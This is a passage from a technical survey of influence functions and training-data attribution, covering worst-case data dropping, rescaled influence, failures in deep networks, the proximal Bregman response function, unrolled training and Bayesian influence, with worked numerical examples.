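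Broderick's own group reached a similar view in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. In data on 65,539 mouse cells, removing 172 cells (0.26%) reversed the association between two genes. Removing the 1% of cells with the highest scores did not, whether the scores were influence estimates or the exact effects of deleting each cell alone. The stepwise method found a suitable set in every real and simulated dataset they tried. With 75,000 observations and 50 predictors, it took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence estimates. They also argue that analysts rarely need the exact worst set, because learning that removing three observations out of 10,000 would reverse a conclusion is almost as informative as learning that removing two would.

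Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solved the search exactly for a single coefficient. With residuals e from the original fit, removing a set of points lowers the slope by

(sum of xe over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points).

Their algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible fall. It gives each point the score xe + ηx², selects the k points with the highest scores, and uses the actual fall from removing them as the next η. In the four-point example, η = 0 selects (1, 3) and one copy of (2, 2.5), and the fall is 0.6. With η = 0.6, (1, 3) scores 2.6 and each copy of (2, 2.5) scores 3.4, so the algorithm selects both copies. Another round selects the same points, and Konrad and Kuschnig prove that removing the final set always produces the largest possible fall.

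Selecting 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds. When there are other predictors, the method adjusts x and y for them only once, before removing any points, so it is exact only for the adjusted data. In seven trials of small loans, including the one in Mexico, the stepwise method often found a different set of observations whose effect was close to the largest. But in a trial in Mongolia, it got stuck on a clearly worse set.

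For regressions with several coefficients, it is still hard to prove that no small set of points is decisive. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, report serious computational bottlenecks in three or more dimensions.

### Rescaled influence

Many users of influence functions need to estimate the effect of removing a given group of examples, rather than find the worst group. Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed the rescaled influence function, which computes a separate Newton step for removing each example and adds up the steps. In linear and logistic regression, this means dividing each influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. One inverse Hessian is still enough for every group.

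They compared the two methods on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, using 1,600 to 9,600 examples and 512 to 3,294 features. Each test removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Rescaled influence was clearly more accurate on every task for test predictions, test losses and training loss, and it usually agreed closely with retraining. It added negligible running time.

Two further experiments confirmed the role of leverage. On film reviews, the methods agreed when there were many more examples than features, but plain influence became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of examples. On the photographs of dogs and fish, which have more features than examples, plain influence was accurate only with a strong penalty. Plain influence also greatly underestimated the effect of a mislabelled image planted in the training data of a truck and car classifier,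 which is a drawback for anyone using influence to detect poisoning.

The results largely resolve the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverage, influence underestimates the effect of removing each group by a similar factor, so it still ranks the groups correctly. But when the task was to distinguish cats from dogs, the factor varied between kinds of group, and plain influence ranked them wrongly.

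Rescaling doesn't account for interactions between the removed examples. In linear regression it gives the sum of exact single deletions, a score that Hu and colleagues had shown can miss the worst set. In the four-point example, it predicts a fall of 0.33 from removing the two copies, but the true fall is 1. The method is also no longer fast for most neural networks, because every example needs its own inverse.

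### When to trust a plain influence estimate

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyzed how the errors of influence and Newton-step estimates grow in logistic regression with d normally distributed features. When a random group of k out of n examples is removed, the two estimates of the parameters differ by order √(kd)(k + d)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors, while the Newton step's own error is only of order kd/n². Removing the group moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n, so the relative error of influence is roughly (k + d)/n, which is small only if k and d are both much smaller than n. The proof assumes that k and d are far below √n, but Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger values.

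Real data can contain duplicates and clusters, so an analyst should also check the particular group. A plain influence estimate is reasonable in a convex model under these conditions:

- The optimiser has reached the minimum, and the risk without the group still curves clearly upwards there.
- The group supplies a small share of the curvature in every direction. If the largest share is μ, the Newton step differs from the estimated parameter change by at most μ/(1 − μ) of that change, measuring distances with the Hessian. A share of 0.1 limits the difference to 11%, but the two copies in the four-point example have a share of 0.8, which allows 400%.
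- The curvature changes little between the old and new parameters. With squared error it doesn't change at all.
- The prediction or loss of interest is nearly linear over the same distance. Otherwise, the analyst should recompute it at the estimated parameters.

For ranking groups, the second condition can be weaker, as long as the influence estimates are too small by about the same factor for every group. None of the conditions limits the relative error for a single prediction, because the estimated effect can be close to zero when the true effect is not. If a conclusion depends on one group, refitting the model without that group is worthwhile.

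## 2019 to 2023: Which assumptions fail in deep networks

In a convex model, refitting always shows whether an influence estimate was right, because there is only one possible fitted model. A neural network can have many minima, its Hessian may have no inverse, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. Models with one or two parameters are enough to show how each of these problems breaks a different step of the derivation.

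### Several minima

The function R(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 has two equally low minima, at −1 and 1, separated by a hump. Suppose the reweighted example has loss θ, so giving it extra weight ε adds εθ to R. The curvature of R, 3θ² − 1, is 2 at both minima, and the example's loss has slope 1. The influence formula therefore predicts that each minimum will move at a rate of −1/2 with respect to ε.

The formula is accurate for each minimum separately. With ε = 0.1, the minimum at 1 moves to 0.946, and the formula gives 0.95. But the tilt also makes one minimum lower than the other. The lowest point of the whole curve is near 1 for every negative ε, however small, and near −1 for every positive ε. Its location jumps by 2 as ε crosses zero, so it has no derivative there.

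In practice the fitted model is wherever training ends, which depends on where it starts. On the original curve, gradient descent in small steps reaches 1 from any positive starting value. With ε = 0.1, the top of the hump moves from 0 to 0.101, and a start just to the left of it now leads to the other minimum:

| Starting value | End of training, ε = 0 | End of training, ε = 0.1 | Actual change | Predicted change |
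|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cold start) | 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 (cold start) | 1 | −1.047 | −2.047 | −0.05 |
| 1 (warm start) | 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 | −0.05 |

A cold start retrains the model from its original initialisation, while a warm start retrains it from the trained parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the formula corresponds more naturally to a warm start, since it describes only the neighbourhood of the trained parameters. Even a warm start can leave that neighbourhood if the change is large. Once ε exceeds 0.385, the right-hand minimum disappears and gradient descent from 1 moves to the left-hand minimum.

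*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists the warm-start assumption and unfinished training as the two large sources of error in influence functions. It adds that combining several trained networks can help with the first.

### Flat directions

A loss can have several minima without its Hessian being singular at any of them, and a singular Hessian causes a different problem. Suppose a model predicts the product θ₁θ₂ and is fitted to the targets 0 and 2 with half the squared error as the loss. The best prediction is 1, and every pair of parameters whose product is 1 achieves it, including (1, 1) and (2, ½).

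At (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 1. The risk has a curvature of 2 in the direction (1, 1) and none in the direction (1, −1), since raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same small amount hardly changes the product. If the target 2 gains weight, the equation H dθ/dε = −∇L requires only that the two parameters' rates of change sum to 1. The rates could be ½ and ½, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. When H is singular, the parameters have no unique response, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats as a basic conceptual problem with applying the classical formula to modern networks.

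The prediction at (1, 1) does have a unique response, because its rate of change is the sum of the two parameters' rates, which is 1 for every solution. This agrees with the weighted mean of the targets, (1 + 2ε)/(1 + ε), whose derivative at ε = 0 is 1. But if the prediction for some test input were θ₁ alone, its response could be ½, 1 or 5, and the training data would not determine which.

Damping adds λ to the diagonal of H, which makes H invertible and so gives a unique solution. Both parameters then change at the rate 1/(2 + λ), and the prediction changes at the rate 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.995 for λ = 0.01 but only 0.5 for λ = 2. More generally, damping multiplies the response in a direction of curvature c by c/(c + λ). With λ = 0.01, the response falls by half where the curvature is 0.01 and by 99% where it is 0.0001, so the choice of λ can determine which training examples look influential.

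Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters during training, also adds curvature. With a penalty of 0.05(θ₁² + θ₂²), the product model's only minima are (0.949, 0.949) and its mirror image (−0.949, −0.949), and the previously flat direction has a curvature of 0.2. Unlike damping, weight decay is also part of the risk that retraining minimises, so it doesn't create a gap between the formula's prediction and the retrained model.

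*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids inverting H by sampling many parameter vectors around the trained one and measuring how the losses on a training example and a test example vary together. The paper reports state-of-the-art performance in predicting the results of retraining experiments.

### Negative curvature and unfinished training

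Suppose that training on the first curve, (θ² − 1)²/4, stops at θ = 0.5 on its way to the minimum at θ = 1. The curvature at 0.5 is −0.25, so the formula gives −1/(−0.25) = 4. It predicts that penalising large values of θ more heavily will raise θ, but the minimum actually moves towards smaller θ at a rate of ½.

Damping can correct the sign of the estimate but not reliably its size. With λ = 0.3 the estimate is −20, forty times too large, and with λ = 1 it is −1.33. The best value would be 2.25, but choosing it requires already knowing the curvature at the minimum. The sampled series that Koh and Liang used to approximate H⁻¹ does worse, because a curvature of −0.25 multiplies each term by 1.25. After 100 steps the terms are almost five billion times as large as at the start.

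Stopping early causes trouble even when the curvature is positive everywhere. Suppose we fit the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by gradient descent and stop at 3 instead of 4. The table compares the influence estimates at 3 with two retraining experiments:

| Number removed | Influence estimate at 3 | Change from 3 after full retraining | Effect of the removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +1.75 | +0.75 |
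| 2 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The middle column adds 1 to every effect, because retraining also finishes the interrupted training. As Koh and Liang argued, this constant shift leaves the order unchanged, but it changes the sizes, and judged by size the 10 now appears to be the least influential number. The influence estimates are closer to the effect of the removal. Bae and colleagues likewise conclude that, for networks, the influence estimate is arguably more useful than the retraining experiment where extra training explains the disagreement.

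### Corners

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, a) for an input a and so have a corner at zero. If the prediction is max(0, θ) and the targets are −1 and 1, the best prediction is 0. At θ = 0, increasing the weight on the target 1 raises the prediction at a rate of 1, but increasing the weight on the target −1 has no effect because the prediction cannot fall below zero. The formula, using the slope to the right of the corner, correctly gives 1 for the target 1 but wrongly gives −1 for the target −1.

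If training had ended at θ = −1, the unit would be inactive, every gradient would be zero, and the formula would assign zero influence to every example. A warm start without the example whose target is −1 would also show no influence, because gradient descent could not change θ. But a cold start from a positive θ would end with a prediction of 1.

Corners seem to be less of a problem in practice, though. A support vector machine usually has several examples that are exactly on the corner of its loss, but a network's units would be exactly at zero only by coincidence. In the most extensive early test of the method, influence estimates were very accurate for at least one small ReLU network.

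### Tests on larger and larger networks

Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi ran that test in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each, because they could use a network small enough to compute its Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one flower at a time, and retrained for 7,500 steps from a warm start. They compared each removal's actual and estimated effects on the test flower with the highest loss, using only the top sixth of the training flowers.

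For a network with one hidden layer of five ReLUs, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001. Widening a one-layer network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation and raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Basu and colleagues attribute the errors partly to this growing curvature. In one of the deeper networks, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact Hessian with the sampled series made only a small difference, so the approximate inverse was not the main cause of the errors.

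They then moved to image networks, retraining without each of the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on one test image. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss. The numbers in the names of the last four networks count their layers:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
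|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Both columns with weight decay clearly decline from top to bottom, but the individual figures are rough. Two unrelated rankings of 40 images have a correlation between −0.31 and 0.31 about 95% of the time, so most of the MNIST results for the deeper networks are compatible with no relationship. Weight decay also helps less consistently than the Iris result suggests, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. The choice of test image mattered too, as ResNet50's correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.09 instead of 0.36 for a test image with a typical loss.

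The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet50 of 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was below 0.15. But the retraining experiment was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images for as long as they had retrained without one image, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily mask the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead, which would have a larger effect. In their preliminary trials with groups, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.21 for a ResNet18 on MNIST.

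### Why the 2017 test looked better

Koh and Liang measured their correlation of 0.86 on a tiny network and only for the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence. Their network had about one parameter for every two training images, whereas the ImageNet network had about 21 for every image. They also retrained from a warm start, which kept each retrained network close to the original, where the formula applies.

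Basu and colleagues repeated the test with a similar network on the same share of MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates for the top 100 images were again good, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. For 100 images at the 30th percentile of estimated influence, the correlations were much lower. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both sets.

Some of the difference between the two sets arises because correlation depends on the spread of the true effects as well as the size of the errors. If the random errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is about 0.96 when the true effects have a standard deviation of 10, but about 0.32 when theirs is 1. Images in the middle of the ranking have similar, small effects, so a low correlation there doesn't mean that the errors are larger. Someone who only wants the few most influential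 examples may not care about their order. It is more worrying that choosing images by their estimates can't reveal an influential image that the formula ranked too low, as the formula does with high-leverage points in regression.

### Disputed causes

Epifano and colleagues doubted that width and depth made the estimates less accurate. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each kind of network, with different random starting parameters, and found no statistically significant effect of either. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with network size, as in the earlier experiment, but the estimates did not become less accurate as it rose. They suggest that the earlier experiment found an effect because it lacked repeated runs and statistical tests.

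The replication by Epifano and colleagues differed from the earlier experiment in two ways. They computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer, which makes the problem convex at any depth, so a large effect of depth would have been surprising. They also removed the 40 flowers with the highest loss, not those with the most estimated influence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their results agreed with the earlier ones, and the influence estimates were much less accurate for LeNet and VGG13 than for a small network.

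Their criticisms of the validation methods are more persuasive. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and they showed two networks that both score about 0.85, although the estimates are close to the actual changes in only one of them. This makes a high correlation less reassuring, but it doesn't excuse a low one. They also tracked the test loss during warm-start retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, as if the parameters had left the original minimum.

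Epifano and colleagues also note that removing one of 60,000 examples changes the weights far less than removing one of 150, and they propose higher-order approximations for large datasets. That seems the wrong remedy, since a first-order approximation becomes more accurate as the change gets smaller. The difficulty is measuring such a small effect against the noise of retraining.

*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) offers a different explanation for why weight decay matters. It studies very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error and a penalty λ on the distance from the initial parameters. Such a network makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel, so the effect of removing an example has an exact formula. The influence formula replaces the example's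 deleted residual in that formula with its ordinary residual, which equals the deleted residual multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage.

A weak penalty lets the network fit each training example closely, so h approaches 1. For an isolated example, whose kernel value is ½ with itself and zero with all the others, 1 − h is λ/(λ + ½). The influence formula then gives half the true first-order effect when λ = 0.5, and about 1% of it when λ = 0.005. Zhang and Zhang prove that the errors depend on how densely the training data surround an example. The influence formula can therefore fail badly even in a network that behaves like a convex model, for the same reason it fails for high-leverage points in linear regression.

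The theorem requires the width to grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of examples, which no real network satisfies. The experiments used much narrower networks, with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units, and the exact kernel formula still predicted the effects of removing influential images, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Wider networks gave better results, so width doesn't in general make influence hard to estimate. Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts and found no strong relationship between any part and network depth.

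### Changing the test image

Earlier in this debate, "fragile" had a different meaning. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the training data fixed and altered the test image to try to change the explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction.

In the influence formula, only the gradient of the test loss depends on the test image. An attacker can differentiate the influence with respect to each pixel and move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the influence of the three most influential training images. Ghorbani and colleagues tried this on an Inception network whose last layer had been retrained on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers, which it did with 97.5% accuracy. Changing each pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 left, on average, only two of the five most influential training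 images in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network's confidence that a picture showed a sunflower increased, but the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

Here too the training problem was convex, so none of the failures described above is responsible. The fixed layers turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features, which changes the test gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that this does not mean the interpretation methods are broken, because the scores can be correct for both images. But a person who controls only the input could mislead someone who audits a model by looking at its most influential training examples. Random changes did much less harm, lowering the rank correlation to about 0.8.

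### Changing the random seed

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They used the same 1,000 training images each time and varied only the random starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they compared the influence scores from two networks. To rule out errors from approximating the inverse, they computed it exactly, with damping.

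| What differed between the two networks | Correlation of influence estimates | Correlation of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Order of the data | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Batch size | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The last column is more troubling, because even a perfect prediction of leave-one-out retraining for one network would have given a developer almost no information about another network trained on the same data. The task may exaggerate the problem, since 0s and 1s are so easy to tell apart that most removals probably have almost no effect and the correlation mostly compares noise. But when K and Søgaard compared only the top tenth of the training images, the leave-one-out lists from two sets of starting parameters still shared only 19% of their images, compared with 10% expected by chance.

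They concluded that influence should be an average over many training runs. Averaging over 20 networks raised the correlation between two independent sets of leave-one-out effects from 0.24 to 0.60 for the digits, but left it near zero in a second task with the letters A and B. Averaging didn't stabilise the influence estimates in either task. Small changes in the damping also altered these estimates a lot, so a few nearly flat directions may have dominated the averages.

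Stability alone is not enough either. The plain product of a training gradient and a test gradient was much more consistent across networks, but even its average over 20 networks failed to pick out deliberately poisoned examples among the letters. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues still counted sensitivity to random retraining and a tendency to miss group effects among the weaknesses of the leave-one-out comparison.

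## Since 2022: What influence estimates measure in deep networks

When an influence estimate disagrees with retraining, either the estimate is inaccurate or the two measure different things. Bae and colleagues separated these possibilities by going from retraining to the influence formula in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

| Step | Change | Name of the resulting difference |
|---|---|---|
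| 1 | Start retraining from the trained parameters, not the original initialisation | Warm-start gap |
| 2 | Penalise distance from the trained parameters, as damping does | Proximity gap |
| 3 | Replace the training losses with a penalty for departing from the trained model's predictions | Non-convergence gap |
| 4 | Replace the network and the losses with local approximations | Linearisation error |
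| 5 | Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

They call the first three differences "gaps" because each is between the answers to two different questions. Only the last two are errors in the usual sense.

For each model, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each of the five steps changed the model's outputs on the training data. In logistic regression, all five changes were small. In the neural networks, the three gaps were larger than the two errors, by a factor of at least ten for most networks. The non-convergence gap was the largest of the five in a small language model, which they had trained for only ten passes through the data because it began to overfit.

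### The proximal Bregman response function

The third step leads to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not it had reached a minimum. To remove an example z, minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x. The three terms do different jobs:

- The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the trained model. D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new prediction exceeds its tangent at the old one. For half the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. For squared error and cross-entropy, this term amounts to training on the model's own predictions in place of the labels.
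- The second term removes the example by rewarding a higher loss on it.
- The third term keeps the parameters close to θₛ. Its strength, λ, is the damping.

Without the second term, θₛ would minimise this objective, because the model already matches its own predictions. The curvature there is G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. G keeps the curvature of the loss but drops the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs, so it has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in those outputs. The original derivation therefore works at θₛ and gives the damped influence formula with G in place of H.

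This fixes one of the earlier failures. When training on the curve (θ² − 1)²/4 stopped at θ = 0.5, the Hessian was −0.25 and the influence formula predicted a move in the wrong direction. If we treat θ² as the prediction and 1 as its target, G is 0.5 and the formula gives a rate of −2. For an extra weight of 0.01 on the example, the predicted move is therefore −0.020, and the PBRF moves by −0.021. But −2 is still four times the rate at which the minimum would move if training had finished.

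### Agreement with the PBRF but not with retraining

In logistic regression, the correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and the changes after retraining was 0.999. In a multilayer network it was 0.03, but the correlation with the PBRF was 0.97. Bae and colleagues also compared five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Correlation with cold-start retraining | Correlation with warm-start retraining | Correlation with the PBRF |
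|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, so most of the retraining correlations could individually be due to chance. The PBRF correlations are far outside that range. For ResNet-20, the rank correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52, so a few large effects may account for much of the 0.93 correlation.

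Basu and colleagues found lower correlations with retraining in deeper networks, but Bae and colleagues, testing one kind of network, found no clear effect of depth on the size of the five differences. The two results are compatible because a correlation can fall when the true effects shrink, even if the differences do not grow. ResNet-20 has the lowest correlation with the PBRF in the table, but one network is not enough to show that depth is the cause.

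Other factors had clearer effects. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error.

### Does the PBRF answer a useful question?

Many people who use influence functions want to know how a model would behave if it were retrained without certain data. A publisher needs to know this to tell whether a model depends on its books, as does a company that must delete someone's records. The PBRF instead describes a small adjustment to a model already trained on the data.

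Bae and colleagues reply that most uses don't need the exact retraining result, and that the PBRF also identifies influential and mislabelled examples. This argument is convincing for the non-convergence gap, which only reflects extra training, but less so for the warm-start gap. The publisher wants to know, among other things, whether training from scratch without some documents would lead to a different kind of model.

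The PBRF is also an easy standard to meet, because Bae and colleagues constructed it to leave out the effects that influence functions miss. Close agreement with it shows that the local approximation is accurate, but showing that the PBRF itself is useful requires separate evidence. The result also depends on the damping term λ, which the analyst chooses. Koh and Liang had reported that the sampled series was more accurate than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced this to software that used different damping for the two methods.

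### How long a prediction stays valid

In 2023, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence estimates and concluded that four of them are repairable:

1. *Convexity.* It is unnecessary if the Hessian is invertible. For small changes in weight, there is a nearby solution at which the gradient of the reweighted risk is the same as the original gradient, even if that gradient was not zero.
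2. *An invertible Hessian.* In their ResNet experiments, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was only of order 0.0001. They suggest holding the parameters fixed in the nearly flat directions and computing influence in the others.
3. *Ignoring the path of training.* The nearby solution may not be where retraining ends, so a method should follow the training steps.
4. *Adding up the steps separately.* TracIn follows the steps but ignores how a change at one step alters the later ones. A corrected formula includes this effect.

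The fifth assumption is that the trained parameters respond almost linearly to a small change in weight. This can fail because two training runs that start together but use slightly different losses may drift apart. Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between them by

CεS(1 + e^(2AS)),

where ε is the change in weight, S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, C limits the difference between the two gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. With A = 1, the bound is about 8 times Cε when S = 1 and about 110,000 times Cε when S = 5.

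Schioppa and colleagues describe the bound as pessimistic. But in experiments with BERT and ResNet models, the derivative of the parameters grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, and the influence predictions became less accurate over time. This happened even when training was deterministic, so random seeds cannot be the whole explanation. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of fine-tuning on a reweighted loss for a limited number of steps. The limit varies because the drift depends on the learning rate and the curvature.

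This is compatible with the small linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues measured, because the PBRF's penalties keep the parameters near their trained values and ordinary retraining does not.

The limit also suggests a use that needs less compute. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions in language and vision tasks by finding influential training examples and taking a few extra gradient steps on them, without retraining from scratch.

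### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling replaces the question about a minimum with one about a particular training run. Keep the initialisation, the order of the examples and the number of steps, and ask how the final parameters would change if one example counted less. For gradient descent with step size η, let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change as the example is gradually removed. Then r₀ = 0 and

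rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇L(z, θₜ)/n.

Muñoz-González and colleagues used the same recursion to construct poisoned data, but applied it to an example's features instead of its weight. TracIn omits the term −ηHₜrₜ, which carries the effect of earlier steps forward.

Two steps of gradient descent on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are enough to show the difference. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.5, the estimate moves to 2 and then to 3, where training stops. Each remaining number keeps a weight of one fifth after a removal:

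| Number removed | Influence estimate at 3 | PBRF, no damping | Unrolled derivative | Actual change when the two steps are repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −1.40 | −1.75 | −1.30 | −1.40 |

Influence approximates the PBRF, while unrolling approximates the result of the repeated run. The two methods disagree most about the small numbers. Removing the 1 should raise the estimate, but it also weakens the early steps that pulled the estimate up from 0, and the two effects nearly cancel. TracIn predicts a change of −1.8 from removing the 10 because it doesn't account for later steps partly undoing an earlier change.

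Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that unrolling tends to be more accurate than influence functions but takes more computation. SOURCE (2024), by Juhan Bae and colleagues, reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the typical gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, calculates the derivative of a run exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their tests because they scale poorly to large numbers of queries. Unrolling is still a linear approximation, so it can also fail when a small change sends the run to a different minimum.

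### When training is random

Fixing the random choices gives a well-defined answer about one run, but those choices usually change when a developer retrains the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the trained model as a random draw and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes. An example can matter because removing it shifts the average prediction or changes how much predictions vary between runs.

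Removing a training point can change the spread of predictions between runs without shifting their mean much. In a small artificial regression, the removal that changed the distribution most had only a modest effect on the mean but sharply increased the spread. Removing a different point shifted the mean most. On MNIST, the method found training images whose removal would make predictions less variable, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

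The main theorem connects unrolling with influence functions. Suppose that stochastic gradient descent, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, converges to a local minimum. As training continues, the unrolled derivative then converges to

H⁺∇L(z, θ̂) + a component in the flat directions.

The pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and maps the flat ones to zero. In the earlier product model, where the data fixed only the sum of two parameters' rates of change, H⁺ gives each parameter a rate of ½. The remaining component, along the flat directions, depends on the history of the training run. The theorem doesn't require convexity, but it requires the example's gradient to have no component in the flat directions, the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues to stay away from zero, and the parameters to approach the minimum fast enough.

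In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled and influence predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. Ignoring the flat directions had little effect because they contributed almost nothing to the measured predictions. But it is unclear how much the theorem explains about models whose training stops long before a minimum, as it does for large language models.

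Another limitation is that the theorem describes each run separately, while removing or reweighting an example can also change how many runs reach each minimum. For example, consider runs on the curve (θ² − 1)²/4 whose starting values are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Adding a small tilt εθ moves both minima by −ε/2, as influence predicts. It also moves the hump between them by about ε, so an extra share ε/2 of the runs ends near −1 instead of 1. This lowers the average final θ by another ε. Influence therefore predicts only a third of the total change in the average, though it is correct for almost every individual run.

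A second theorem avoids this problem by assumption. It assumes that training samples parameters with probability proportional to exp(−β × risk) and lets β grow until almost all the probability is at the global minima of the risk. Shifting each sampled model by its influence estimate is then the best small adjustment for turning the distribution before an example is reweighted into the distribution after. The theorem also assumes that the reweighted example has the same loss at every global minimum, so reweighting it can't favour one minimum over another.

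Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". If removing an example shifts a prediction by 0.01 on average, and the prediction varies across repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1, about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it are needed for the shift to be twice its standard error. A low correlation in a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence against an influence estimate.

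### Covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

Kreer and colleagues also work with a distribution of models, but they use it to avoid inverting the Hessian. They draw parameters θ near the trained ones, θ̂, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

where γ controls how tightly the draws stay around θ̂. Raising the weight of example z by a small δ multiplies each probability by exp(−δL(z, θ)) before normalisation. Parameters that fit z badly become less likely, and differentiating the average of any quantity φ gives

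Bayesian influence = −Cov(L(z, θ), φ(θ)).

If two examples' losses rise and fall together across nearby models, giving more weight to one therefore lowers the average loss on the other.

For the mean of the five numbers with γ = 0, the draws have a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1/5. The covariance between θ and the 10's loss is −1.2, so the Bayesian influence of the 10 on the mean is 1.2, the same as the derivative with respect to the 10's weight calculated at the start. With γ = 1, the variance falls to 1/6 and the influence to 1, as it would with damping. In general, the leading term of the Bayesian influence is the damped influence, and further terms reflect how the loss differs from a quadratic.

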